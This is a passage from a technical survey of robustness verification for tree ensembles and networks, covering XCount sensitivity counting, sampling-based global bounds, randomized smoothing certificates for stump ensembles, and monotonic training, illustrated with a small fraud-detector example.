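Varshney and colleagues avoid the problem for trees by constraining the ratios between class probabilities. If the winning class must be at least twice as probable as every other class, the sums of exponentials cancel, and the condition becomes that its raw score must exceed each of the others by at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This condition is exact and linear, so it would work equally well for a network.

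Chen, Liao and colleagues used their integer program to check tree ensembles and linear models, but tested their neural networks, which had two hidden layers of 200 to 500 units each, only by attacking them. For cryptojacking, the integer program proved the high-confidence property for the boosted trees. The attack found no violation of that property in the ordinary network, so they recorded the result as unknown.

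## Measuring how much of the input space violates a property

A sensitive pair found by a solver proves that a violation exists but doesn't show how common violations are. In the cod-rna ensemble from the previous section, each of the eight features could flip a confident answer, but the solver's results don't show whether a feature does this only for a rare combination of values or for half of all inputs.

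*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) introduces XCount, a tool that estimates how many threshold cells contain inputs from which a permitted change moves the score by more than a stated amount, rather than only whether any do. Counting is harder than finding one example. Programs that search for a single solution to a logical formula routinely handle millions of variables, but programs that count all the solutions handle far fewer.

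### Counting cells by hand

XCount uses the same yes-or-no variables and ordering constraints as the solvers. Write s(b) for the score of the threshold cell given by a permitted combination b, and let J be the set of features that may change. The count is

$$C=\#\big\{b:\ \text{some } b' \text{ agrees with } b \text{ outside } J,\ \text{differs from } b \text{ in at most } d \text{ variables, and has } |s(b)-s(b')|>G\big\}.$$

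The change may cross at most d thresholds, however far apart they are. The gap G is a difference in score, so a cell can count as a violation even if its class never changes.

The two small trees from the previous section have six threshold cells, with these scores:

| Amount | iPhone | Android |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 dollars | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| 100 up to 150 dollars | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 150 dollars or more | 0.4 | 1.0 |

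With G = 0.5 and d = 1, changing only the device moves the score by 0.3, 0 and 0.6 in the three rows, so only the two cells in the last row count and C = 2. Changing only the amount, by one step up or down a column, can move the score by more than 0.5 from every cell except the Android cell below 100 dollars, so C = 5. By this measure, the detector depends more on the amount than on the device.

### Algebraic decision diagrams

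An algebraic decision diagram is a graph that computes a number from yes-or-no variables. It starts at the root, follows one of two edges at each variable it tests, and ends at a number. Every path tests the variables in the same order, and paths can share nodes where their remaining steps are identical. For the two small trees, the diagram can first test whether the amount is below 150 dollars. If the amount is 150 dollars or more, the device determines the score. Otherwise, the diagram tests whether the amount is below 100 dollars, and the device matters only if it is. The diagram covers all six cells with four test nodes and five final numbers.

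A program can add or subtract two diagrams by working through them together, one variable at a time. This allows an exact count in principle. The program turns each tree into a diagram, adds the diagrams, copies the sum with new variables for the features in J, and subtracts one version from the other. It then replaces each final number with 1 if it exceeds G and 0 otherwise, and counts the combinations that lead to 1. To match the definition, it must count a cell only once, even if it has several partners. Naik and colleagues' published pseudocode omits that step and counts pairs, which would give 3 instead of 5 for the amount.

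The main obstacle is memory, because the diagram for the sum grows quickly as trees are added or become deeper.

### Splitting the problem and merging the counts

A feature with n thresholds has n + 1 intervals. XCount treats each pair of intervals within d thresholds of each other as a separate subproblem, which avoids building the full sum. Fixing the two intervals determines the outcome of every test on the changeable feature, so XCount can remove the branches that neither input can reach.

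It then subtracts the two versions of each tree before summing over the trees. For the device, tree A's two versions differ only at 150 dollars and above, by 0.6, and tree B's differ only below 100 dollars, by 0.3. The sum exceeds 0.5 only at 150 dollars and above, which gives the two cells found by hand. Any tree that doesn't test the changed feature contributes zero, much as unaffected leaves cancel in the integer program of Varshney and colleagues.

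Subproblems can overlap. When the amount may change, the step between the lowest and middle intervals yields two cells, both for iPhones, and the step between the middle and highest intervals yields four. Adding these gives six, because the middle iPhone cell appears in both. A real ensemble can have far too many violating cells to list, so XCount estimates the size of the union from a pool of sampled cells. It works as follows:

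1. Count the current subproblem's solutions exactly from its diagram.
2. Delete from the pool every cell that this subproblem also covers.
3. Draw new cells from the subproblem at random, so that each enters the pool p times on average. The rate p starts at 1.
4. Whenever the pool would grow too large, halve p and discard each sampled cell with probability one half.

The final estimate is the size of the pool divided by p. For example, a pool of 5,000 cells with p = 1/1,024 gives an estimate of 5.12 million cells. Because of the second step, whether a cell is in the pool depends only on the last subproblem that contains it, so overlaps don't inflate the total.

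Naik and colleagues prove that the estimate is within a relative error e of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ, if the pool's limit is the larger of

$$\frac{12\ln(24/\delta)}{e^2}\quad\text{and}\quad 6\left(\ln\frac6\delta+\ln m\right),$$

where m is the number of subproblems. With e and δ both at 0.1, as in the experiments, the first expression is about 6,600. The probability here refers only to XCount's own random draws. It has nothing to do with which inputs the classifier will receive.

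### How far it scales

The evaluation used 3,194 instances from ten datasets. Each instance had 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6 and between 18 and 4,597 thresholds. It concerned one feature, with d = 1, and was limited to 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. The comparison included two general-purpose counting programs, Ganak and ApproxMC, which were given the same problems as logical clauses.

| Method | Type of count | Instances solved |
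|---|---|---|
| One diagram for the whole ensemble | Exact | 153 |
| ApproxMC | Approximate | 579 |
| Ganak | Exact | 721 |
| XCount | Approximate | 1,552 |

The order-of-magnitude improvement that the paper claims holds against the single diagram, but XCount solved only about twice as many instances as Ganak. It failed on more than half of the full set and finished fewer than half of the instances with more than 400 thresholds. XCount's estimates were within 10% of the exact count on 99% of the instances that Ganak also finished, though those instances were presumably easier.

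XCount solved 345 of 509 further instances from the Adult census data. It solved 197 when it added the trees before subtracting, and 289 when it merged the counts exactly instead of by sampling. Subtracting tree by tree therefore raised the number solved more than sampling did.

### Does regularization lower the count?

Naik and colleagues also used the count to study L1 regularization, which in XGBoost penalizes the absolute values of the leaves and discourages extra splits. They trained ensembles of 20, 30 and 40 trees on the Adult data, at depths 3 and 4, with penalties of 0, 1, 5 and 10. All the ensembles had an accuracy of about 86%. For each of 13 features, they divided the count at each penalty by the count at penalty 0. This ratio tended to fall as the penalty rose, which they take as evidence that the count measures overfitting.

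A simpler explanation may be that the penalty shrinks leaf values, while the test used a fixed score gap of 0.5. Halving every leaf value in the two small trees would lower the device count from 2 to 0 without changing any payment's class. The study also left out cases where the unpenalized model had no violating cells, and there the count could only have stayed at zero or risen. Counting class changes, or scaling the gap to the spread of each model's scores, would be a fairer test.

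### Counts, volumes and probabilities

Naik and colleagues imagine a regulator who allows a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. A share of cells is a poor measure of how much of the input space is sensitive. Suppose payments range from zero to 1,000 dollars, 20% of the payments on each device are for 150 dollars or more, and the device may change, with G = 0.5 as before. Each device gets half the weight in the volume calculation.

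| Variant of the detector | Share of cells | Share of volume | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 85% | 20% |
| Amounts capped at 10,000 dollars instead | 33% | 98.5% | 20% |
| Redundant threshold at 50 dollars | 25% | 85% | 20% |
| Redundant threshold at 500 dollars | 50% | 85% | 20% |

The redundant thresholds split cells without affecting any score. An owner could meet the 1% limit by adding 97 of them below 100 dollars, so that 2 of 200 cells would violate the property. An auditor could delete thresholds that have no effect, but the owner could then give each one a tiny effect. Something similar can happen without bad intent, since training may place many nearly identical thresholds where data are dense.

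Extra thresholds can even remove all violations. With d = 2 and G = 1.6, an Android payment that rises from below 100 dollars to 150 or more is a violation because its score changes by 1.8. Adding a redundant threshold at 125 dollars puts three thresholds between those amounts, so the violation count falls from 2 to 0.

In the regularization study, Naik and colleagues avoided part of this problem by pooling the thresholds of all four models they compared, so that every model had the same cells. The ratios still depend on which models are in the pool.

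All three measures add up a weight w(c) over the violating cells:

$$\sum_{c\ \text{violating}} w(c).$$

Weighting each cell by 1 gives the count, weighting it by its size gives the volume, and weighting it by the chance that an input falls in it gives the probability. Volume depends on the units and caps that the analyst chooses. Most people want the probability, but computing it requires a model of the inputs.

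In *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024) compute such probabilities for random forests and ReLU networks. Their method divides the input space into regions described by linear conditions and integrates a probability density over each. The density can be a learned model, such as a tree that stores a probability in each leaf, and is uniform by default. They acknowledge that the method needs several advances before it can handle large systems.

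### Sampling inputs for networks

Large networks have too many linear regions to enumerate, so most quantitative methods sample inputs instead. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) generates artificial images by feeding random noise to a generative network, then checks each image for local robustness and reports the share that pass.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, give a stronger result from a similar procedure. They draw inputs from the data distribution and record two numbers for each: the classifier's confidence, and the distance r to the nearest input of another class, as reported by a local robustness check. They want a bound on how often a confident input is fragile:

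$$\Pr\big(r(X)<\rho\ \big|\ \text{confidence}(X)\ge\kappa\big)<\frac{\alpha}{p_{\min}}.$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the share of inputs with confidence at least κ, and the sample has to support that bound too.

On a plot of distance against confidence, the violations for a given ρ and κ fill a corner region where distance is below ρ and confidence is at least κ. A large enough sample will, with high probability, include a point from every corner region that has probability α or more. Such a sample is called an ε-net, with ε = α, and any corner region that contains none of its points has probability below α.

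Corner regions in a plane are simple shapes, so the required sample size n doesn't depend on the number of input features, the number of classes or the type of model:

$$n\ge\frac{2}{\alpha\ln2}\left(\ln\frac2\delta+2\ln(2n)-\ln\big(1-e^{-n\alpha/8}\big)\right).$$

For α = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, this gives 989,534 inputs. About 46,000 would be enough for a single pair of ρ and κ fixed in advance, because the chance of missing a region of probability α in n draws is at most $e^{-\alpha n}$. The larger sample covers all pairs at once, so the analyst can read off a distance for each confidence level afterwards. The highest confidence levels, which few samples reach, have no conditional guarantee.

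With $p_{\min}$ = 0.01, at most 1% of future inputs at or above the chosen confidence are less robust than stated. The probability of drawing a sample that makes this bound false is also at most 1%.

The experiments covered 40 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the largest with about 9.5 million parameters. According to Blohm and colleagues, exact global verifiers can handle only networks with hundreds of parameters. In 211 of 230 runs, the bounds held on separate test images at every confidence level. Five of the six failures on one MNIST network came from a single split of the data. Runs took from a few seconds to about five hours.

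The guarantee is weaker for the largest networks because their local check was an attack that follows the score's gradient, so the bound limits only how often that attack succeeds within ρ. The other experiments used a verifier that gives a sound lower limit on the distance. Because the verifier is slower, these experiments sampled only 31,635 images and used a looser bound of 5%.

The other weakness is the source of the samples, which were validation images with random noise added. Blohm and colleagues prove that if the sampling distribution differs from the real one by at most Λ in the probability of any event, the bound becomes

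$$\frac{\alpha+\Lambda}{p_{\min}-\Lambda}.$$

At α = 0.0001 and $p_{\min}$ = 0.01, a difference of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to about 12%, and a difference of 0.005 makes it useless. The evidence that the bounds carry over to clean images therefore comes from the test results, and the theorem adds little.

### What applies to trees unchanged

*Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* uses only the model's outputs on sampled inputs to bound the probability that a prediction is robust to a random change in a random input. The method applies to any classifier, including tree ensembles.

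*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also uses random inputs and random changes, but it needs scores as well as classes. It estimates the risk carefully at some inputs, then fits a linear model that predicts the risk at other inputs from the mean and spread of their margins. The linear model may fit trees poorly because many small changes leave a tree's score unchanged.

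The theorem by Blohm and colleagues applies to trees without changes, but the gradient attack doesn't work on them because a tree's output is a step function, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. An exact or sound tree verifier can replace the attack, though it must read the thresholds and leaf values. For a single tree, each check takes linear time, so checking a million samples would be feasible.

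| Method | What it needs | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| XCount | Thresholds and leaf values | Only the tool's own sampling |
| Morettin and colleagues | The whole model and an input distribution | The input, and the change when it models noise |
| Blohm and colleagues | Confidence and a local check | The input |
| *Probabilistic Global Robustness Verification of Arbitrary Supervised Machine Learning Models* | Predictions, if used with sampling alone | The input and the change |

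Methods that use only a model's outputs need many runs when violations are rare. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which uses such a method to check networks after a compiler has optimized them, needs millions of runs to compare two models at violation rates near one in 10,000.

### An attacker does not sample

A random change to an input is much less likely to alter its classification than a deliberately chosen one. For example, the two small trees classify a 169-dollar payment as fraud. If the amount changes uniformly at random by up to 20 dollars in either direction, it has a 1 in 40 chance of falling below 150 dollars, so the payment is 97.5% robust by that measure. But a fraudster can lower the amount to 149 dollars and avoid the fraud classification every time. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) distinguish having no harmful changes from having a low proportion of them, and point out that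 sampling can't determine with certainty even whether the proportion is low.

A sound local check covers changes chosen by an attacker, but the starting input is still drawn at random. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed probabilistic robustness, which assumes that real inputs come from a non-adversarial distribution. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) similarly argues that a low average rate of failed certification may be enough because most inputs are clean. Neither assumption holds when an attacker searches for inputs where the check fails, so the guarantee no longer applies.

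If one payment in 10,000 is a suitable starting point, random search needs about 10,000 attempts on average to find one, and a solver with access to the model may find one directly. The fraudster can then reuse it. A low rate slows down a fraudster who has to guess and loses an account after each failure, but that protection comes from the bank's other controls as much as from the model.

If an attacker can choose the inputs, only a count of zero violations is enough. XCount can prove that the count is zero because it counts the solutions to each subproblem exactly and uses sampling only to merge the results. If no subproblem has a solution and d is large enough to cross every threshold of a feature, no change to that feature moves the score by more than G. This is the stability property of Chen, Liao and colleagues. Proving it takes more work than the published experiments did, since a feature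 with 50 thresholds has 100 subproblems at d = 1 and 2,550 when d has no limit. The experiments also rounded leaf values to three decimals. With 100 trees, this rounding could shift the difference between two scores by up to 0.1, so a proof would have to allow for that in the gap.

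## Random smoothing, and its exact computation for trees

A stump's output jumps at its threshold, so it has no slope limit, but averaging its output over noisy copies of the input removes the jump. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs a classifier, called the base model, on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The procedure as a whole is called the smoothed classifier. Moving the input a little shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. The new distribution mostly overlaps the old one, so each class's share of the answers changes gradually, even if the base model's output jumps.

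### The radius for one stump

Take a stump that returns class 1 when x is above 0, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noisy input is above 0 with probability

$$p(x)=\Phi(x/\sigma),$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The step has become a smooth curve. If we apply the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$ to this probability, we get x/σ, a straight line with slope 1/σ.

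With σ = 0.5 and x = 0.3, p is Φ(0.6), or about 0.726. The transformed value is 0.6 and its slope is 2, so the input has to move by 0.6/2 = 0.3 before the probability falls to one half and the class can change. This is exactly the distance from x to the threshold.

We could also use the slope of p itself, which is at most about 0.4/σ, or 0.8 here. That gives a smaller radius, 0.28. The difference is larger at x = 1, where the radius is 0.6 instead of 1, because p flattens out as it approaches 1.

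### Why the radius holds for any base model

Suppose an arbitrary base model returns class 1 on a share p of the noisy copies of x, and an attacker moves the input to x′. We want to know how far that share can fall. It falls most if the base model returns class 1 on exactly those noisy points that are much more likely to come from x than from x′. With Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two likelihoods depends only on the position along the line through x and x′. The worst base model is therefore a single threshold perpendicular to that line, which is the stump we have just examined. So for every base model,

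$$\Phi^{-1}(p(x'))\ \ge\ \Phi^{-1}(p(x))-\frac{\|x'-x\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

If p(x) is above one half, class 1 keeps its majority at every point whose L2 distance from x is below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) credits Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter with the proof and extends the method to other kinds of noise.

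If the noise on each feature is uniform between −λ and λ, the L1 radius is 2λ(p − 1/2). The L-infinity radius with d features is $2\lambda-2\lambda(1.5-p)^{1/d}$, which shrinks quickly as features are added. For a 784-pixel image with λ = 1 and a unanimous vote (p = 1), the L1 radius is 1, but the L-infinity radius is below 0.002.

### From one input to all pairs

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, state the certificate for one input at a time. A global bound follows in one step. The inequality above holds for any x and x′, so we can exchange them and combine the two results:

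$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(p(x))-\Phi^{-1}(p(x'))\big|\ \le\ \frac{\|x-x'\|_2}{\sigma}\quad\text{for all }x,x'.$$

Smoothing thus gives any base model, even a tree ensemble, a global slope bound of 1/σ. The abstention rule for networks then applies unchanged. If the smoothed classifier abstains whenever its certified radius is ε/2 or less, no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes.

For a single stump, the rule abstains within ε/2 of the threshold for any σ. Measuring the distance to the threshold gives the same band, so smoothing has no advantage here. Smoothing is more useful when an attacker can spread an L2 budget over many features. According to Horváth and colleagues, exact verification of tree ensembles against such an attacker is intractable in most settings.

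### Sampling for networks

For a deep network, nobody can compute p exactly, so programs estimate it from samples. Horváth and colleagues describe typical settings of 100,000 noisy copies per input and a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. With these settings, even if all the copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p is only 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 3.8σ. A radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same class.

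Sampling also weakens the global guarantee, because the slope bound holds everywhere for the true average, but the deployed classifier only estimates that average. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) therefore bounds the error of the prediction separately from the error of the certificate. At a 0.1% error rate, a million certificates could include about a thousand false ones. An attacker who can resubmit an input may also get a new random draw each time.

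### An exact sum for stumps

For an ensemble of stumps, Horváth and colleagues compute p without sampling. They first merge the stumps on each feature into one step function, as in the exact check under L-infinity. The noise acts on each feature independently, so the outputs of these step functions are independent too. A program can then go through the features one at a time and record the probability of every possible total. If feature i contributes $v_{ij}$ on its j-th interval, and the noisy value lands there with probability $q_{ij}$, the update is

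$$P_i(t)=\sum_j q_{ij}\,P_{i-1}(t-v_{ij}).$$

For example, suppose a fraud detector adds contributions from two numerical features, the payment amount in hundreds of dollars and the account's age in years. The amount contributes 0.1 below 1, −0.9 from 1 up to 1.5, and 0.4 from 1.5 upward. The age contributes 0.1 below 1 and −0.2 otherwise. The detector classifies a payment as fraud if the total is zero or more. We smooth with σ = 0.5 and look at a $175 payment from a six-month-old account.

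The noisy amount falls in the three intervals with probabilities 6.7%, 24.2% and 69.1%. The noisy age is below one year with probability 84.1%. Combining them gives five totals:

| Total | How it arises | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1.1 | Middle amount, old account | 3.8% |
| −0.8 | Middle amount, new account | 20.3% |
| −0.1 | Low amount, old account | 1.1% |
| 0.2 | Low amount, new account; or high amount, old account | 16.6% |
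| 0.5 | High amount, new account | 58.2% |

The last two rows give fraud a probability of 74.8%, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 0.667, or about 0.33.

Two different combinations led to the same total of 0.2, and the program needs only one entry for both. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, but the number of distinct totals does not if every leaf value lies on a grid, so merging keeps the table small. Horváth and colleagues round the leaf values to a grid of typically 100 steps between 0 and 1, so 500 stumps have at most 50,001 totals. The result is exact for the rounded ensemble, which is the one they deploy. Grids finer than about 50 steps made little difference in most of their tests.

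The program certified about 2,000 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6 in roughly 1.2 seconds with more than 500 stumps. On the digits 1 and 5, exact computation raised the average certified radius by 33.1% compared with drawing 100,000 samples per image, because the sample size no longer limited the radius.

### Numerical and categorical features together

Horváth and colleagues don't add Gaussian noise to categorical features, such as a phone's operating system, because it is meaningless for such features. They calculate how much the attacker could lower the score by changing each categorical feature, add up the largest drops the budget allows, and shift the whole table of totals by that sum. They then compute the radius for the numerical features from the shifted table.

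In the example, suppose an Android phone adds 0 to the total and an iPhone adds −0.3. If the fraudster switches from Android to an iPhone, every total in the table falls by 0.3, and only the last one stays at zero or above. The probability of fraud is then 58.2%, which gives a radius of about 0.10. The payment stays in the fraud class if the fraudster switches phones and also changes the amount and the account's age by an L2 distance of less than 0.10.

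The midpoint argument also extends this certificate to pairs. Suppose two payments come from different phones, their numerical features are at most ε apart, and both have a joint radius above ε/2. Both certificates then cover a payment from either phone whose numerical features are halfway between theirs, so the two payments have the same class.

Horváth and colleagues tested joint certificates on two tabular datasets, Adult and Credit, using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes. On Adult, it was 77.5% without an attack and fell to 61.7% when the attacker could change one categorical feature and move the numerical ones by 0.25. On Credit, it fell from 74.1% to 47.7%, which is below the 50% that a classifier that always gives the same answer would score at every radius.

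They also correctly emphasize that, at numerical radii of 0.75 and above, models with categorical features beat purely numerical ones even when the attacker changes two categories. But at 0.75 the figures are 29.3% against 27.4% on Adult and 19.2% against 17.7% on Credit, all far below 50%.

### Stumps trained for the noise

A stump ensemble trained on clean data may become very inaccurate when smoothed. On a breast-cancer dataset with σ = 1, smoothed stumps trained on clean data classified only 26.3% of test records correctly, while those trained on noisy samples classified 99.3% correctly.

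Horváth and colleagues also train without sampling. For each proposed threshold, they compute the exact probability that noise sends each training record left or right, and count the record on both sides, weighted by those probabilities. They choose the threshold that best separates the weighted classes, and set each leaf to the weighted share of class 1 among the records that reach it. This gave 100% accuracy on the same data. At an L2 radius of 0.5, it certified 86.1% of records, compared with 75.2% for training on samples.

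They then add two forms of boosting. In the first, each new stump corrects the score that matters for the certificate instead of the typical score. For example, a radius equal to σ requires a majority of 84%, so for a class 1 record the method aims to raise the 16th percentile of the noisy scores above the cut-off. The second trains several stump ensembles in turn, giving more weight to records that still lack a certificate, and combines their predictions by vote. If three equally weighted ensembles agree on a class with radii of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the vote has a radius of 0.6, because two of the three predictions are guaranteed up to that distance.

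The table compares certified accuracy with that of an earlier method by Wang and colleagues (2020), which bounds the score of an unsmoothed stump ensemble. FMNIST-Shoes is a two-class set of clothing images.

| Dataset | Distance and radius | Wang and colleagues | Smoothed stumps | Smoothed and boosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | L2, 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | L2, 0.8 | 63.4% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
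| FMNIST-Shoes | L2, 0.4 | 51.5% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| Breast cancer | L2, 0.7 | 60.6% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| MNIST, 1 or 5 | L1, 1.0 | 83.8% | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| Diabetes | L1, 0.05 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 72.1% |

The gains are large on images and modest on the diabetes records. They come from a different classifier and different training as well as a different proof, so they don't show how loose the earlier bound was on its own models. The breast-cancer figures are less stable than the others. In five-fold cross-validation with σ = 4, the share certified at an L2 radius of 1.0 averaged 15.5%, with a standard deviation of 21.5 percentage points.

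### Deeper trees

A single tree of any depth also allows an exact computation. The noise is independent across features, so the probability of landing in a leaf box with limits $l_j$ and $u_j$ is

$$\prod_j\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{u_j-x_j}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{l_j-x_j}{\sigma}\right)\right].$$

Features that the path doesn't test contribute a factor of 1. Horváth and colleagues extend their table of totals to several deep trees, but the method requires that no two trees use the same feature, because sharing a feature makes their outputs dependent. They consider this limitation minor because deeper ensembles have been more sensitive to L1 and L2 changes than stumps. That is a reason to train stumps, but it doesn't help someone who already has a boosted ensemble, in which trees usually share features.

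Averaging the scores instead of counting votes avoids the problem. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when trees share features, so a program can add up every leaf's value times its probability. The slope bound still applies if we first rescale the score to lie between 0 and 1, because the argument about the worst base model also covers models that return a class with some probability. But rescaling can make the certified radius small. If 100 trees each contribute between −0.5 and 0.5, the total could range from −50 to 50. An average score of 3, which would be a confident answer in a boosted ensemble, becomes 0.53 and certifies a radius of only 0.075σ.

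### Deleting features at random

Gaussian noise is little use against an L0 attacker, because replacing even one feature can be an enormous change in L2 distance. Levine and Feizi hide features instead. They keep k of the d features, chosen at random, and mark the rest as missing. The base model classifies what is left, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. If an attacker changes ρ features, a vote can change only when at least one of them is among the k that were kept. So for every pair of inputs that differ in at most ρ features, the share of votes for any class differs by at most

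$$\Delta=1-\binom{d-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k}.$$

This bound is already global, and it holds for any base model that accepts missing values. On MNIST, with 45 of 784 pixels kept, changing eight pixels gives Δ = 0.378, so a class with more than 87.8% of the votes keeps its majority after any such change. For the guarantee about pairs, the classifier can answer whenever one class has more than 68.9% of the votes, because the vote shares of two inputs with majorities that large for different classes would differ by more than Δ.

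With these settings, the smoothed classifier was 96.7% accurate and had a certified radius of at least eight pixels for more than half the test images. The strongest attack tried had to change a median of 31 pixels. Much of that gap may come from the certificate, which cannot exceed 11 pixels at k = 45 even if the vote is unanimous, because Δ passes one half at 12 pixels.

### Replacing features at random

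Lee and colleagues keep each feature with probability α and otherwise replace it with another permitted value. To find the worst base model, they sort the possible noisy inputs by how much more likely they are to come from x than from x′, as in the Gaussian case. For one changed feature with two possible values, the condition for a certificate works out as

$$p>1-\frac{1-\alpha}{2\alpha}.$$

At α = 0.8, the setting used for black-and-white MNIST images, a class needs 87.5% of the votes. The bound certified 92.1% of test images against one changed pixel and 77.4% against two. An exhaustive search over all such changes found true figures of 95.4% and 92.6%, so the bound is nearly tight for one pixel and quite loose for two.

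Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of eight pixels on MNIST, compared with four for this method. They attribute the difference to the missing-value marker. With random replacement, the base model can't distinguish replaced pixels from genuine ones, so it gets less information from the same number of genuine pixels.

The general bound assumes the worst possible base model, but a known tree may be much more robust. Lee and colleagues compute the exact worst case for a tree with yes-or-no features that tests each feature at most once. Working up from the leaves, their program finds the lowest probability that an attacker can force at each node with a given number of changes. It tries every way to divide those changes between the node's own feature and its two branches. Suppose a tree tests the first feature, then returns the second if the first is 1 and the third if it is 0. With α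 = 0.8, the input (1, 1, 1) gets class 1 with probability 0.80. The worst single change lowers this to 0.32, while the general bound guarantees only 0.20.

On a dataset of molecules with 1,024 yes-or-no features, the exact probability and the general bound differed by an average of 0.358 for one changed feature and 0.402 for two. Smoothing also visibly affected the tree itself. In an ordinary tree without smoothing, changing one feature was always enough to push the predicted probability to the wrong extreme.

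### Noise for sparse data

Flipping every feature at the same rate destroys sparse data, in which almost all entries are zero. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, give the example of a citation network with 2,810 nodes. Flipping 1% of the possible links adds about 28 false links per node, compared with only about six real ones. They therefore use separate probabilities, $p_-$ for turning a one into a zero and $p_+$ for turning a zero into a one.

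If the attacker deletes a single one, the condition for a certificate becomes

$$p>1-\frac{p_-}{2(1-p_+)}.$$

With $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$, a majority of 69.7% is enough to certify against an attacker who deletes a single 1, and 82.5% is enough against one who adds a single 1. Flipping every bit with probability 10% would require 94.4% in both cases. The separate rates remove many 1s but add few false ones, which preserves more of the data and hides the attacker's changes better.

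In a test on the node attributes of a network, the average certificate with these rates covered 9.99 deletions or 3.38 additions. With equal rates of 10%, it covered 2.03 of either, and with random deletion that kept 20% of the entries, it covered 2.01. The advantage that Levine and Feizi found on images therefore disappears on sparse data.

Bojchevski and colleagues also made the computation much faster. The method of Lee and colleagues sorts up to $(d+1)^2$ groups of noisy inputs. For pictures the size of ImageNet's, this took about four days for each noise level and radius, although the results can be reused for any model. For yes-or-no features, the newer method needs only $r + 1$ groups for $r$ changes, however many features there are. Its noise still acts on each feature independently, so a program could compute the exact vote for a stump ensemble as it does with Gaussian noise.

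### Voting over groups of features

Hammoudeh and Lowd avoid randomness altogether in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ_0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023). Their method, feature partition aggregation, divides the features into separate groups, trains one model on each group and lets the models vote. Each feature belongs to one group, so an attacker who changes r features can affect at most r votes. Each affected vote can cost the leading class one vote and give one to its rival. If the two classes have $n_1$ and $n_2$ votes, the answer cannot change as long as

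$$n_1-n_2>2r.$$

For example, if 25 models vote 18 to 7, the lead is 11, and changing any five features cannot change the winning class. If the classifier abstains whenever the lead is r or less, no two inputs that differ in at most r features get different classes. The models can be ordinary boosted ensembles, and the votes are counted exactly.

The protection extends to training, since a data supplier that controls r features in all the training records and test inputs can still corrupt at most r models. The paper reports stronger guarantees than random deletion gives, and describes the method as the first to certify individual predictions against combined attacks on training data and inputs. However, no model can use an interaction between features in different groups. The fraud tree from the first section, for example, could not apply a different limit to each phone if the amount and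 the device were in separate groups.

### What the owner of a tree gives up

A smoothing certificate holds for the smoothed classifier and may not hold for the original. In the two-feature example, the smoothed detector has a certified radius of 0.33 around the 175-dollar payment. This radius covers a 145-dollar payment from the same account, which the smoothed detector classifies as fraud with a probability of 61.5%. But the original ensemble gives that payment a score of −0.8 and lets it through. The certificate therefore protects a bank only if the bank runs the smoothed detector.

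The two classifiers can differ even more. In one experiment on the digits 2 and 6, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and uniform noise of up to 2 in either direction, Horváth and colleagues found that every threshold lay below −1 or above 1.9. No pixel can cross these thresholds without noise, so the unsmoothed ensemble gives every image the same answer. The smoothed classifier can tell the digits apart only because of the noise. With a threshold at 2, for example, noise never pushes a black pixel (0) above the threshold, but it pushes a white pixel (1) above it a quarter of the time.

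Smoothing also makes a tree harder to read. In the original fraud tree, one path, such as "Android, 150 dollars or more", explains a decision. The smoothed tree's output depends on every leaf the noise can reach, each weighted by a probability. Stump ensembles lose less readability if the designer averages scores instead of votes. Their average score is still a sum of one curve per feature, so an auditor can plot each curve and see how much the amount or the account's age contributed.

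## Training classifiers so that a certificate exists

Smoothing certifies a different classifier from the one the designer trained. To certify a tree ensemble itself, the designer usually has to train it to satisfy the property. Chen, Liao and colleagues checked ordinary models on 13 combinations of dataset and global property. XGBoost ensembles satisfied only one. Neural networks violated 12, and attacks did not settle whether they satisfied the last one. Ordinary training only rewards correct answers on the training examples, but a violation can involve two inputs unlike any of them.

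### Monotonic trees and networks

Monotonicity is the easiest global property to build in. XGBoost enforces it at each split on a constrained feature by requiring the value on the lower side to be no higher than the value on the upper side.

Later splits could still undo this. Suppose a tree splits payments at 150 dollars, with a value of 0.0 below and 0.6 above. Below 150 dollars, a second split gives Android payments 0.7 and iPhone payments −0.7. Above 150 dollars, a split on the account's age gives new accounts 1.0 and old accounts 0.2. The score of an Android payment from an old account then falls from 0.7 to 0.2 as the amount passes 150 dollars. XGBoost prevents this by taking the midpoint of the first split's two values, 0.3, as a ceiling for every leaf below 150 dollars and a floor for every leaf above.

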